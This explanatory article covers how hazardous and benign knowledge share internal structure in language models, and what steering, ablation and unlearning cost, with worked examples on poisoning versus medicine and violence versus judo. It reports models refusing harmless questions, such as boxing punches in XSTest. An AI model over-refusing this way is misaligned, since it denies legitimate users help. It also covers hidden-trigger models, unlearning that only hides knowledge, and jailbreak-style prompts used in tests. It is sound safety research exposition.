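# How dangerous knowledge is entangled with benign knowledge in language models, and what steering models away from it costs

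## How language models hold knowledge and how steering changes it

Dual-use knowledge is knowledge that serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a great deal of it because their training text includes textbooks, research papers and manuals. Developers want a model that helps a pharmacist or a vaccine researcher but is useless to a poisoner. They have tried altering a model's internal signals while it runs, retraining it to forget, editing it, and keeping material out of its training data. With all of these methods, the model tends to lose useful knowledge along with the dangerous knowledge.

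In chemistry, for example, the same knowledge of how a compound reacts and what it does to a living body is used to design drugs, to check whether a pesticide is safe for the people who spray it, and to poison someone. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Its *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that a toxic chemical counts as a weapon under the treaty unless somebody developed, produced, stockpiled or used it for a purpose the treaty does not prohibit. Those purposes include industry, agriculture, research and medicine, according to *Fundamental Provisions* from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. An inspector can ask a factory what a tank of chemicals is for, but a fact about toxicity has no purpose attached and is the same in a safety manual as in a poisoner's notes.

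Weakening a model's knowledge of toxicity also creates a safety risk. Campbell, Herington and White (2026) argue in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* that good toxicity predictors catch compounds that would otherwise hurt people by accident. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a group of scientific advisers, cites software that predicted toxicity for 190,000 chemicals with an average balanced accuracy of 87% across nine kinds of test, against 81% reproducibility for the animal tests themselves. Drug developers and regulators want that software to be as accurate as possible, but the advisers warn that such tools could reduce the expertise and time someone needs to design a toxic chemical. Campbell, Herington and White add that a person who means harm still has to get materials and equipment, make the chemical and deploy it, and could fail at any of those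 steps.

### Knowledge, capability and willingness

A developer worried about misuse might try to change what knowledge a model holds, what it can do with that knowledge, or whether it refuses to help. People often confuse these three, which matters when someone reports that a model has "lost" a dangerous ability.

Knowledge is the information a model has stored and can draw on. Capability is the ability to use that information, such as by combining facts into a plan that works or finding out why a procedure failed. Willingness is whether the model helps when asked. Developers usually change willingness through refusal training, in which they show the model many harmful requests paired with refusals until it refuses similar ones. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) classes refusal training as suppression, which hides a capability but leaves it in the model, rather than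 removal, after which nobody could bring it out again.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how networks store concepts, describes a case where a model held knowledge but did not reliably use it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions without a mistake, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when harmful intent was added to the questions. No facts had been removed from the model between the two tests. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the knowledge is gone.

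A model can also keep a capability after particular facts are removed. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that a large model may be able to reconstruct a dangerous capability from benign facts that nobody thought to remove. Campbell and colleagues saw something similar in much simpler networks that predict a numerical property of a molecule. Leaving the sensitive examples out of the training data did not stop these networks from extrapolating to them. Language models differ from property predictors, so the result carries over only loosely, but a model that learns the general rule can also apply it to the omitted cases.

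### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a stored list of numbers for each one. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result back to them, so each token's list gradually comes to reflect the surrounding text as well as the token itself. The model uses the last layer's list to compute a probability for every token that might come next. A token's list at any layer is called an activation.

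A language model's weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed, while its activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a particular text. The small models that Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* have 16 layers, 254 million weights and 1,024 numbers in each activation.

A layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The feed-forward part then works on each token separately, and it consists of neurons, 4,096 per layer in these models. A neuron has two fixed lists of weights, a key k and a value u, each as long as the activation h. It first takes the dot product k · h, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The dot product is large when the lists point the same way and zero when they are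 perpendicular. A simple function φ then turns that number into a firing strength, and the neuron adds its value list, scaled by that strength:

neuron's contribution = φ(k · h) u

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the output of a feed-forward layer as the sum of its neurons' contributions, plus some constant terms. The names "key" and "value" come from comparing the layer to a lookup memory. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that each key matches a pattern in the text and each value favours the tokens that tend to follow it. On this view, a model holds a fact about chemistry through certain neurons that fire on certain text and push the activation in a certain direction.

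### Directions and features

An activation of 1,024 numbers is a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, and a fixed vector in that space is a direction. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers often look for concepts in directions instead. A feature is a direction that appears to track one recognisable concept; Shi and colleagues give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. The working assumption, which the field calls the linear representation hypothesis, is that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

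h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here each w is a feature's direction and each f is the amount of that feature in the text. The formula is an approximation, and it fits some concepts badly. For instance, researchers have found that GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, which a single direction cannot describe.

Later layers use a feature by taking a dot product, just as a neuron does with its key. If v is the direction a layer reads along, and the first feature is the one it is after, the result is

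v · h = (v · w₁)f₁ + (v · w₂)f₂ + (v · w₃)f₃ + …

The first term is the signal. The rest is cross-talk, which vanishes only if the other features present are perpendicular to v. Networks seem to hold more features than they have dimensions (superposition), in which case some of the directions have to overlap.

### Subtraction and ablation

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding, subtracting or removing a direction in its activations while it runs. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) gives a harmless example. The open model Llama-3.1-8B wrote a neutral scene when asked for a short story. Adding a "Paris" direction to its activations about four fifths of the way through the layers moved the same story to a Parisian street with the Eiffel Tower, and the prose stayed fluent.

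To push a concept down, one subtracts. For a direction v of length one and a chosen strength a, the new activation is

h' = h − a v

This lowers the reading along v by exactly a, whatever the text is about. Researchers usually try several values of a. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), which tests directions for emotions, sets the step at 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the activation's length. This scaling makes pushes along different directions equal in size, but they can still have very different effects on what the model writes.

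Ablation removes the whole component along v instead:

h' = h − (v · h)v

Since v · v = 1, the dot product of v with the right-hand side is v · h − v · h, so the reading is now zero for every text, and there is no strength to choose. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of why models sometimes slip into a different way of responding, applied the formula at every layer, using a direction fitted to a behaviour it labels derailing. Derailed answers fell from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50 in one half of the experiment and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23, so the effect was specific to the fitted direction and did not come from merely disturbing the model. But ablating the fitted direction also changed the wording of every answer, including those that had never derailed.

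An invented example with two numbers per activation shows how benign knowledge gets hurt. Let the direction for poisoning be v = (1, 0) and the direction for medicine be m = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length one, and they overlap, since v · m = 0.6. A purely medical text with 3 units of medicine and no poisoning at all gives

h = 3m = (1.8, 2.4)

The text's reading along the poisoning direction is 1.8, all of it cross-talk. Ablating v changes the activation to (0, 2.4). This lowers the reading along the medicine direction from 3 to 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92, removing over a third of the medical signal from a text that had nothing to do with poison. Subtracting with a = 2 lowers that reading slightly further, to 1.8. If the two directions were perpendicular, ablation would leave the medicine reading at 3, but subtraction would still push the poisoning reading down to −2, a value that no text may normally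 produce.

### Where the vector comes from

Nobody hands the developer v. The common way to get it is the difference in means, for which one collects two contrasting sets of texts, one that shows the concept and one that does not, runs both through the model, and subtracts the averages:

v = (average activation on set A) − (average activation on set B)

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives this recipe and uses the whole dataset as set B when no matched contrast set exists. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) takes the activation only at the last token of the user's instruction, just before the model starts to answer, and scales v to length one so that the strength setting alone determines the size of the added vector. Each layer and token position yields its own candidate vector. According to *High-Dimensional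 Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), some researchers choose the one with the most visible effect by hand, and others use a statistical score.

The method is crude but fairly stable. *From Behavior to Mechanism* fitted its direction separately on each half of the data, and the two results had a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 would mean identical directions). The same comparison gave 0.29 for a more elaborate estimate.

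A stable v can still capture more than the intended concept, because the difference in means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. If set A holds questions about misusing pathogens and set B holds small talk, much of v will represent biology in general, and subtracting v will suppress that too. A set B of ordinary biology questions should come closer to isolating the misuse. So part of the damage to benign knowledge can come from the choice of texts used to compute v.

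### Changing the weights instead

Unlearning means changing a trained model's weights so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. The developer needs a forget set, texts whose knowledge is to go, and a retain set, texts whose knowledge is to stay. One simple procedure adjusts the weights to minimise

(prediction error on the retain set) − λ × (prediction error on the forget set)

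where λ sets how hard to push. The minus sign makes the model worse at the forget set on purpose. For dangerous knowledge the forget set is only a sample, and the aim is for the model to lose the whole subject behind it, which makes success hard to define and harder to check.

A third set, the adjacent set, contains texts on subjects close to the removed one, where damage is most likely. The unlearning procedure doesn't need to use it. Wybitul and colleagues drew all three sets from Wikipedia. Biology articles formed the forget set, articles on medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences formed the adjacent set, and nearly everything else, from geography to history, formed the retain set. They used the adjacent articles only for measurement. Without them, no one would notice if a model still did well on history and geography but had lost much of its knowledge of medicine.

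Steering changes h only while it is applied, and it leaves every k and u unchanged. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without steering, which is why Siddiqui and colleagues say that steering can only suppress knowledge. Unlearning changes the weights, so the change is part of every copy of the model. In principle this can remove knowledge, though the same paper cites several studies in which supposedly unlearned knowledge came back. Changing the weights also doesn't avoid the overlap between dangerous and benign knowledge. If a neuron fires on both a pathogen and a vaccine, it adds the same u in both cases, so a developer who changes u for the pathogen also changes it for the vaccine.

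With any of these methods, a model may lose benign knowledge along with the dangerous knowledge. This loss is collateral damage, and a method that causes little of it has high specificity. Some collateral damage may come from poor technique, such as a badly chosen contrast set or too large a value of a, and better technique would fix this. It may also come from entanglement, the sharing of internal structure between two bodies of knowledge, so that changing one tends to change the other. If so, part of the damage comes from the model itself, and better technique alone will not remove it.

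## Why a dangerous capability has no single switch

If a model stored all its information about poisons in one place, a developer could turn that place off and leave the rest alone. To test whether models work this way, researchers can start with a single harmless fact, which is much smaller than a dangerous capability, and switch off parts of the model until it gets the fact wrong.

### Tracing one fact through a model

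Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied single neurons in the open model Llama-3.1-8B for *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. Most researchers had given up on this approach because so many neurons fire on unrelated kinds of text. Shone and Dunlap looked instead at each neuron's output side, its value list u. They read these lists with the J-lens, an Anthropic tool that shows which words a list makes the model more likely to produce. Because these readings could be wrong, they also switched neurons off, or moved their output to other layers, and checked what the model did.

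The researchers usually had to switch off many neurons to remove a fact. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, 15 of the 18 test facts took between 44 and 273 neurons to remove, in a model with about 460,000. The probability of the right answer fell gradually as the researchers switched off more of the relevant neurons.

The 44 neurons are only about one in 10,000, but a developer probably can't use them as a switch, because other knowledge depends on them too. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons behind a fact generally represent concepts related to it, and other facts also depend on those concepts.

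One test fact was that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. When the researchers intervened on the neurons behind it, 新智元 reports, the model instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer. It had apparently kept the surrounding knowledge and filled the gap with a plausible name. A model with a similar gap in toxicology could give a pharmacist a plausible wrong answer, which may be worse than no answer.

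Unrelated subjects can also share a neuron. One neuron in the model pushes it towards the word "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. A developer who removed this neuron to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking tools would also remove some of the support for an answer about the New Testament. The model might still name the program, since other neurons could push towards the same answer. The developer would have little warning, because the existing automated description of what makes this neuron fire doesn't mention John.

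### Superposition, the older explanation

In 2023, Anthropic researchers reported on the site Transformer Circuits Thread that a single neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suggested superposition as one potential cause. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Any one neuron then belongs to many combinations, so it seems to respond to a mix of unrelated inputs.

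The same crowding happens to directions. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so a network that stores three features in two dimensions has to let them overlap. The best it can do is to spread them evenly, 120 degrees apart. Suppose the features are poisons, medicine and farming:

poisons w₁ = (1, 0)

medicine w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

farming w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

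The dot product of any two of the three directions is −0.5. A text about medicine alone gives h = w₂, and the readings along the three directions are −0.5 for poisons, 1 for medicine and −0.5 for farming. If the next layer sets negative readings to zero, only the medicine reading remains. The same works for a text about poisons alone or farming alone. So two dimensions can hold three features without error as long as only one appears at a time.

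A guide to treating sick cattle contains both medicine and farming. Its activation is

h = w₂ + w₃ = (−1, 0)

Medicine and farming now each read 0.5, half their proper strength, and poisons reads −1, which has no effect on the next layer. The activation still represents the guide's subject. If a developer then ablates the poisons direction, the guide's component of −1 along that direction is removed, which takes the activation to (0, 0) and all three readings to zero. The model loses all information about the guide's subject, even though the guide never mentioned poison. For the text about medicine alone, the same ablation only lowers the medicine reading from 1 to 0.75.

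Real activations have thousands of numbers and the overlaps are mostly much smaller, so one ablation rarely does anything this drastic. But the example shows why superposition works for a network and causes trouble for anyone who edits it. Superposition depends on features being rare, so that few of them appear in the same text, and on later layers discarding small or negative values. Shi and colleagues describe an even tighter case, with two features in one dimension. A readout that can only take weighted sums leaves at least half of the variation in each feature unexplained, but one that also sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly as the features become rarer. The network has learned to separate overlapping features in this way, and ablating a direction changes the values it uses to do so.

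### The case for tidy neurons

Superposition is one possible explanation for polysemanticity, a neuron's tendency to fire on unrelated things, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that there can be other causes. For example, two features in two dimensions can be perpendicular to each other but each at 45 degrees to the two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap. A developer who found the right direction could remove one feature and leave the other untouched. If all polysemanticity were of this kind, a clean switch would be much more plausible.

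Shone and Dunlap challenge the older view by looking at what neurons output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning in most of the other layers they moved it to. The "John" neuron fires on two unrelated subjects but adds the same word both times, so it counts as having a single function by this standard.

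Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, reached a similar view from another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass, prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that affected the model far more than their others.

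They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. A second model, given only the description, was 95% accurate at telling random text from a passage that made the neuron fire. Using the descriptions, the agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Some neurons still had several unrelated roles.

Cammarata, a co-author of that study, goes further. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that presents itself as a working hypothesis, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. The essay counts the two signs of a neuron's firing separately, because of how neurons work in recent models. Each has a second key g, called the gate, and its firing strength is

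SiLU(g · h) × (k · h)

SiLU stays near zero for negative inputs and rises for positive ones, so the gate largely determines whether the neuron fires, and k determines the sign. A neuron that fires negatively adds −u, which can mean something very different from u. The "John" neuron's gate is open only when it fires negatively. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of these positive and negative halves have one main job and about 7% have two related ones, while 2–4% are not yet understood.

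These figures depend on how one defines a single job, as both Goodfire pieces acknowledge. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) also questions how widely the sparsity result applies, since it comes from one model. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that handles every token. When that expert is also counted, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Across 23 open models, inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. From the smallest model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

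Even if Goodfire is right that nearly every neuron has one describable job, one job can serve many subjects. Developers would have a far better list of the model's parts, but a neuron that adds the word "John" would still be useful in text about both hacking and the Bible. A neuron that represents cell membranes or boiling points would also have one clear job, and many harmless texts would need it.

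The two accounts differ on which benign knowledge is at risk. Under superposition, as Cammarata describes it, a network that runs out of room packs unrelated things together because they rarely occur at the same time, so suppressing knowledge of a poison could damage knowledge of some arbitrary, distant subject. In Cammarata's alternative, recursive generalisation, neurons branch out from one pattern to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself". In image models with less room, Cammarata found neurons that covered broader concepts, such as a single car neuron for many kinds of car. If language models represent pathogens this way, a neuron might cover dangerous strains along with the weakened strains in vaccines. Suppressing that neuron would mostly damage knowledge of the closest legitimate subjects, which is arguably worse for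 anyone who wants to remove knowledge of poisoning while keeping knowledge of medicine.

### From facts to a capability

A capability becomes dangerous through a combination of skills and knowledge. Someone planning a harmful chemistry project would want a model that can read technical prose, do arithmetic, order steps and troubleshoot, and that knows a lot of textbook chemistry. Students and laboratory technicians use all of these every day. A few pieces of knowledge may be specific to the harmful project, but most of what makes the model useful to that person is ordinary.

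There is some direct evidence that models build bad behaviour from ordinary parts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, some with hidden triggers. They found that this extra training reused neurons whose functions dated from the original training. Most of the unlearning methods they tested also appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. The reuse result concerns behaviours added by later training, so it only suggests that knowledge learned from the original training text is built from ordinary parts too.

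Every useful project also needs the parts of a dangerous capability that all harmful projects share, such as planning, so a developer who removed them would make the model useless. The parts that only harmful projects need are narrower and safer to remove, but a capable model may be able to reconstruct them.

Against this one can argue that a chain breaks at its weakest link. If a project has ten steps and the model is hopeless at one of them, the other nine don't matter much, so a developer needs to find only the one step that has no legitimate use. This is a serious argument, and it is the best reason to go on trying to remove narrow facts. It works less well if removal is partial. Take an invented case in which a model gets each of ten independent steps right 90% of the time. It completes the whole chain with probability

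0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Cutting the success rate of the most distinctive step from 90% to 50% lowers the chance of completing all ten steps to 0.9⁹ × 0.5 ≈ 0.19. Cutting every step from 90% to 80% lowers it to 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. So a slight general weakening can reduce the dangerous capability more than heavy damage to its most distinctive step. But the general weakening also gives a chemistry student worse answers to everything. A developer who measured only the dangerous capability would prefer it, even though it does more harm to legitimate users.

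### Refusal behaves differently

Unlike its knowledge, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests behaves much like a single direction in its activations. This makes sense because refusing is one decision applied to many kinds of request, which a single signal can carry, whereas knowledge consists of thousands of facts that must be kept distinct. Refusal is also added late in training. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, cite earlier work that compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The places where the models stored facts stayed largely the same, while the refusal directions changed substantially.

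In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that unlearning answers to some harmful requests made models less likely to answer others. Unlearning answers about theft, for example, also reduced answers about bombs. This is hard to reconcile with the view that dangerous knowledge is scattered, because removing some of many separate pieces shouldn't affect the rest. They took 200 harmful requests from a standard test, applied several unlearning methods to the answers to 100 of them, and tested the models on the other 100. To make the test harder, they wrapped the requests in ten hand-written prompts of the kind people use to get round refusals. Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 74.2% of the unseen requests before unlearning, and to between 1.7% and 14.6% afterwards, depending on the method.

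Refusal training explains only part of the effect. One of the methods trained refusals alongside the unlearning, but two methods without any refusal examples also generalised to the unseen requests. After training, the models also gave the harmful answers themselves an extremely low probability. Zhang and colleagues give two main reasons for the generalisation. The first is that the activations for harmful answers cluster together, apart from those for harmless answers, so pushing a model away from 100 harmful answers also pushes it away from others nearby. The second is that the text of harmful answers is similar, since they share some practical steps and tend to open with the same eager phrases.

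Both reasons suggest that the models mainly lost a kind of answer rather than knowledge. The study counts even a racist joke as harmful knowledge, and knowing how to phrase one has little to do with knowing chemistry. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, including chemistry and biology, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell only from 67.8% to 67.4% under the method that included refusals, so it can't have lost much scientific knowledge. But the same method also raised its refusal rate on a set of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous from 4.0% to 29.6%. A method that pushes activations away from the harmful cluster, without training refusals, raised that rate only to 5.2%, so most of the extra refusals were avoidable.

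The methods did worst on open-ended requests, such as writing a post arguing that disabled people are a burden on the economy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the material being too dispersed. Such an argument has no fixed steps, and a model can assemble it from ordinary knowledge about economics and persuasion.

### Toxicity and hazardous knowledge

Knowledge is made up of many parts, and not every behaviour is a single direction either. Toxicity, the tendency to produce abusive language, has no one direction that holds throughout the model. Atil and colleagues compared toxicity directly with hazardous knowledge in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (weights).

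For hazardous knowledge they used texts on biosecurity and cybersecurity as the forget set. At a chosen layer, training turned the activations on these texts towards a fixed random direction r, by minimising

1 − cos(h, r)

One term in the training loss was meant to scramble the model's internal representation of hazardous text, so that later layers could not extract anything useful from it. A second term of the same form kept the activations on ordinary Wikipedia text pointing in the same direction as before.

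When they applied the same objective to toxic text, toxicity fell by only 2–3%. They then wrote a different one. At each of nine layers, spread from early to late, they fitted a direction tᵢ that separates toxic from non-toxic text, and trained the model to minimise

(h₁ · t₁)² + (h₂ · t₂)² + … + (h₉ · t₉)²

where hᵢ is the activation at the i-th of these layers. This is zero only when the activation has no component along the toxicity direction at any of the nine. Toxicity now fell by 6–24%, depending on the model.

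They start explaining the difference with how a model recalls a fact. Earlier studies they cite found information about the subject of a sentence mostly in the early layers and information about the object a little later. The last token becomes important from the middle layers on. Recall therefore follows a fairly definite route, and scrambling the activations at one point can block everything further along. A fact can still depend on dozens of neurons, since many neurons can contribute along the same route.

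Toxicity doesn't seem to depend on a single route through the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the toxicity directions at different layers mostly had cosine similarities below 0.5, so a direction fitted at one layer is a poor match for another. Within a single layer, many of the activation's dimensions contributed to the direction, so a small set of neurons probably doesn't control toxicity. If the toxic signal is removed at one layer, the model can presumably rebuild it at the next. The new objective changed both the target directions and the number of layers, so we can't tell which change contributed more to the increase from 2–3% to 6–24%. However, separate runs with different sets of layers supported using several widely spaced layers.

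Matching the objective to the target didn't guarantee success with hazardous knowledge either. Atil and colleagues gave each model a score that combined how much hazardous knowledge it had lost with how much general knowledge it had kept. Their method raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.28 to 0.43 but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.29 to zero.

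## Steering against violence and what it does to martial arts

Suppose a developer steers a model away from violence so that it stops helping people plan assaults. Judo coaches, boxing doctors and self-defence instructors also use the model, and many of their questions involve one person using force on another. Nobody seems to have measured what such steering does to a model's knowledge of martial arts, so the worked example below uses invented numbers. The closest real experiments tested models on violent requests, military questions and harmless questions that sound violent.

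### The squared-cosine rule

Take the same two directions as in the example of poisoning and medicine, but let v = (1, 0) now stand for violence and m = (0.6, 0.8) for martial arts. Because both have length one, their dot product of 0.6 is also their cosine. A passage that explains a judo throw, with 5 units of martial arts and no violence, has the activation

h = 5m = (3, 4)

Ablating v leaves (0, 4) and lowers the martial-arts reading from 5 to 3.2, a loss of 36%.

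That 36% is the square of the cosine. If the cosine is c and the passage contains an amount s of martial arts, its reading along v is sc. Ablation therefore removes sc units of v, and each unit removed lowers the martial-arts reading by c. The total loss is sc², a fraction c² of the original s.

Subtraction follows a different rule. Subtracting 4v gives (−1, 4) and a reading of 2.6, a loss of 48%. In general, subtracting av lowers the martial-arts reading by ac for every text, so the loss grows in proportion to both the strength and the cosine. For the judo passage, the losses are:

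| Cosine | Ablation | Subtracting 2v | Subtracting 4v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 12% | 24% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 24% | 48% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 36% | 72% |

Ablation does much less damage when the overlap is small. It also removes the same share of the martial-arts reading from every purely martial-arts text, whereas subtraction removes the largest share from texts that mention martial arts only briefly. For example, if a passage has 2 units of martial arts instead of 5, subtracting 4v lowers its reading from 2 to −0.4.

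But ablation also removes a distinction that the model needs. A passage in which someone uses the same throw to injure a stranger has 3 units of violence on top of the martial arts, so its activation is (6, 4). After ablation it is (0, 4), the same as the judo lesson's. *Representation Surgery* (2024) warns that a model that loses the concept of toxicity may no longer be able to tell toxic text from non-toxic text, and could produce more toxic text as a result. Similarly, a self-defence instructor who asks when force becomes excessive needs a model that can tell defence from assault.

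The rule describes a reading inside the model, so a 36% lower reading doesn't mean 36% more wrong answers. Cosines are also only a rough guide to real side effects. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, cite work showing that making two directions perpendicular doesn't guarantee independent behaviours. The general trade-off does appear in real models, though. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, steered Gemma-2-9B at different layers and found that more effective steering against unsafe output went with a larger loss of general ability.

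### Where the overlap comes from

Some of the overlap probably comes from the subjects themselves. Texts about assaults and judo both use words such as "strike", "choke" and "opponent", and both describe people gripping, falling and losing consciousness. Any neuron that represents one of these will fire on both kinds of text. The two differ mostly in consent, rules and purpose, which a passage may convey in only a few words.

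The developer's choice of contrast texts can also increase the overlap between the steering direction and martial arts. Suppose the first number now measures intent to hurt someone and the second measures physical fighting, so a judo lesson lies along (0, 1). The stories of assault in set A average (4, 3), because the people in them mean harm and also fight. If set B contains cake recipes, which average (0, 0), the difference in means is (4, 3), or (0.8, 0.6) at length one. Its cosine with the judo direction is 0.6, so ablating it reduces the judo lesson's fighting component by 36%, as before.

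If set B instead contains judo lessons that average (0, 3), the fighting components cancel and the difference is (4, 0). Ablating that vector leaves the judo lesson unchanged. An even mixture of recipes and judo lessons gives (4, 1.5), which has a cosine of about 0.35 with the fighting direction, and ablating it removes about 12% of the judo lesson's fighting component. Fight manuals that average (0, 5) would overcorrect, giving (4, −2) and a cosine of about −0.45. Subtracting that vector would push the model towards fighting, and ablating it would still remove 20% of a judo lesson's fighting component.

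Xenos and colleagues tested the effect of skewed data by building steering vectors for ten concepts from texts of which about 90% came from a single group of topics. A vector made by comparing averages had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic's own direction. Its score, which combines how well the steered text expresses the concept with its relevance and fluency, was 46% lower than with a balanced set. A corrected vector, which drops the directions that vary more in other concepts than in the target, had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic and kept 88% of its score. Skewed examples also affect image steering. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an "age" direction built from descriptions of young women and old men, which changed people's gender as well as their age.

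The problem may also affect research on harm. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) fitted 55 directions in Llama-3.1-8B for kinds of harm ranging from weapons to employment scams. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among them. This may be because the model has one general concept of harm. But Shah and colleagues contrasted every kind of harm with the same 10 ordinary instructions, so the directions may partly represent whatever makes a text unlike those instructions. The ten words that scored highest for weapons at one layer included "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the", and nine of the ten were also in the top ten for data theft at another layer. Words such as "attack", which judo coaches also use often, scored high for weapons too.

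Checking that v separates harmful from harmless text won't reveal the problem. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares harm directions extracted in different ways. The directions clearly differed, yet each scored between 0.91 and 0.99 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) at separating harmful from harmless text under the other's conditions.

A safer approach is to keep the subject fixed and change only the attitude. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes such a contrast set on physical force. One instruction is to answer as someone who thinks force is sometimes justified for a good end, and the other is to answer as someone who thinks it never is. Both sides discuss force, so much of the shared subject should cancel. But the second attitude rejects all force, so steering towards it would probably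 also make the model worse at advising on legitimate self-defence.

### The closest real experiment

In *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models*, Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) steered two older models away from particular categories of harm, including physical harm and a category covering hate, harassment and violence. They built two versions of each steering vector, one by contrasting harmful questions with harmless questions on the same topic, and the other by contrasting harmful questions with generic instructions.

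The generic version mostly did better than the same-topic version, although the arithmetic above suggests that the same-topic version should do less damage. For the category that includes violence, both versions cut Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers from 92.5% to zero. The same-topic version lowered the model's helpfulness score from 0.955 to 0.519, while the generic one raised it from 1.012 to 1.220. In Llama-2-7B, the same-topic version reduced unsafe answers in that category from 80% to 65%, and the generic one eliminated them.

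One possible reason is that closely matched texts leave only a small difference between the averages, and more of that difference is noise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that same-topic vectors worked better when they discarded the half of the pairs with the smallest differences. They suggest that the model can't easily separate the harm from the topic in the discarded pairs.

However, they measured helpfulness and coherence only on harmful questions, so a vector that suppressed everything to do with fighting, including judo, would not have scored lower for it. The generic version may well have been better at stopping violent answers but worse for martial arts, and the experiment can't show whether it was.

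### What a judo coach would notice

The most obvious loss would be refusals of harmless questions. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Of these, 25 mention violence or crime in a safe setting, such as landing a knockout punch in boxing. With Meta's original standing instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 and partly refused the other. It often identified the setting as a game or a sport but refused anyway. Without those instructions, it still fully refused 15. GPT-4 fully refused none, so a model can be fairly safe without fully refusing such questions.

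Those refusals came from training and instructions, and steering might produce fewer or more. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that models with other added defences refused more of the XSTest questions than of ordinary harmless ones, though the amount varied with the model and the defence. Vocabulary seems to be a large part of the cause. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which examined requests from people defending computer systems in authorised competitions, models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of equivalent requests without them.

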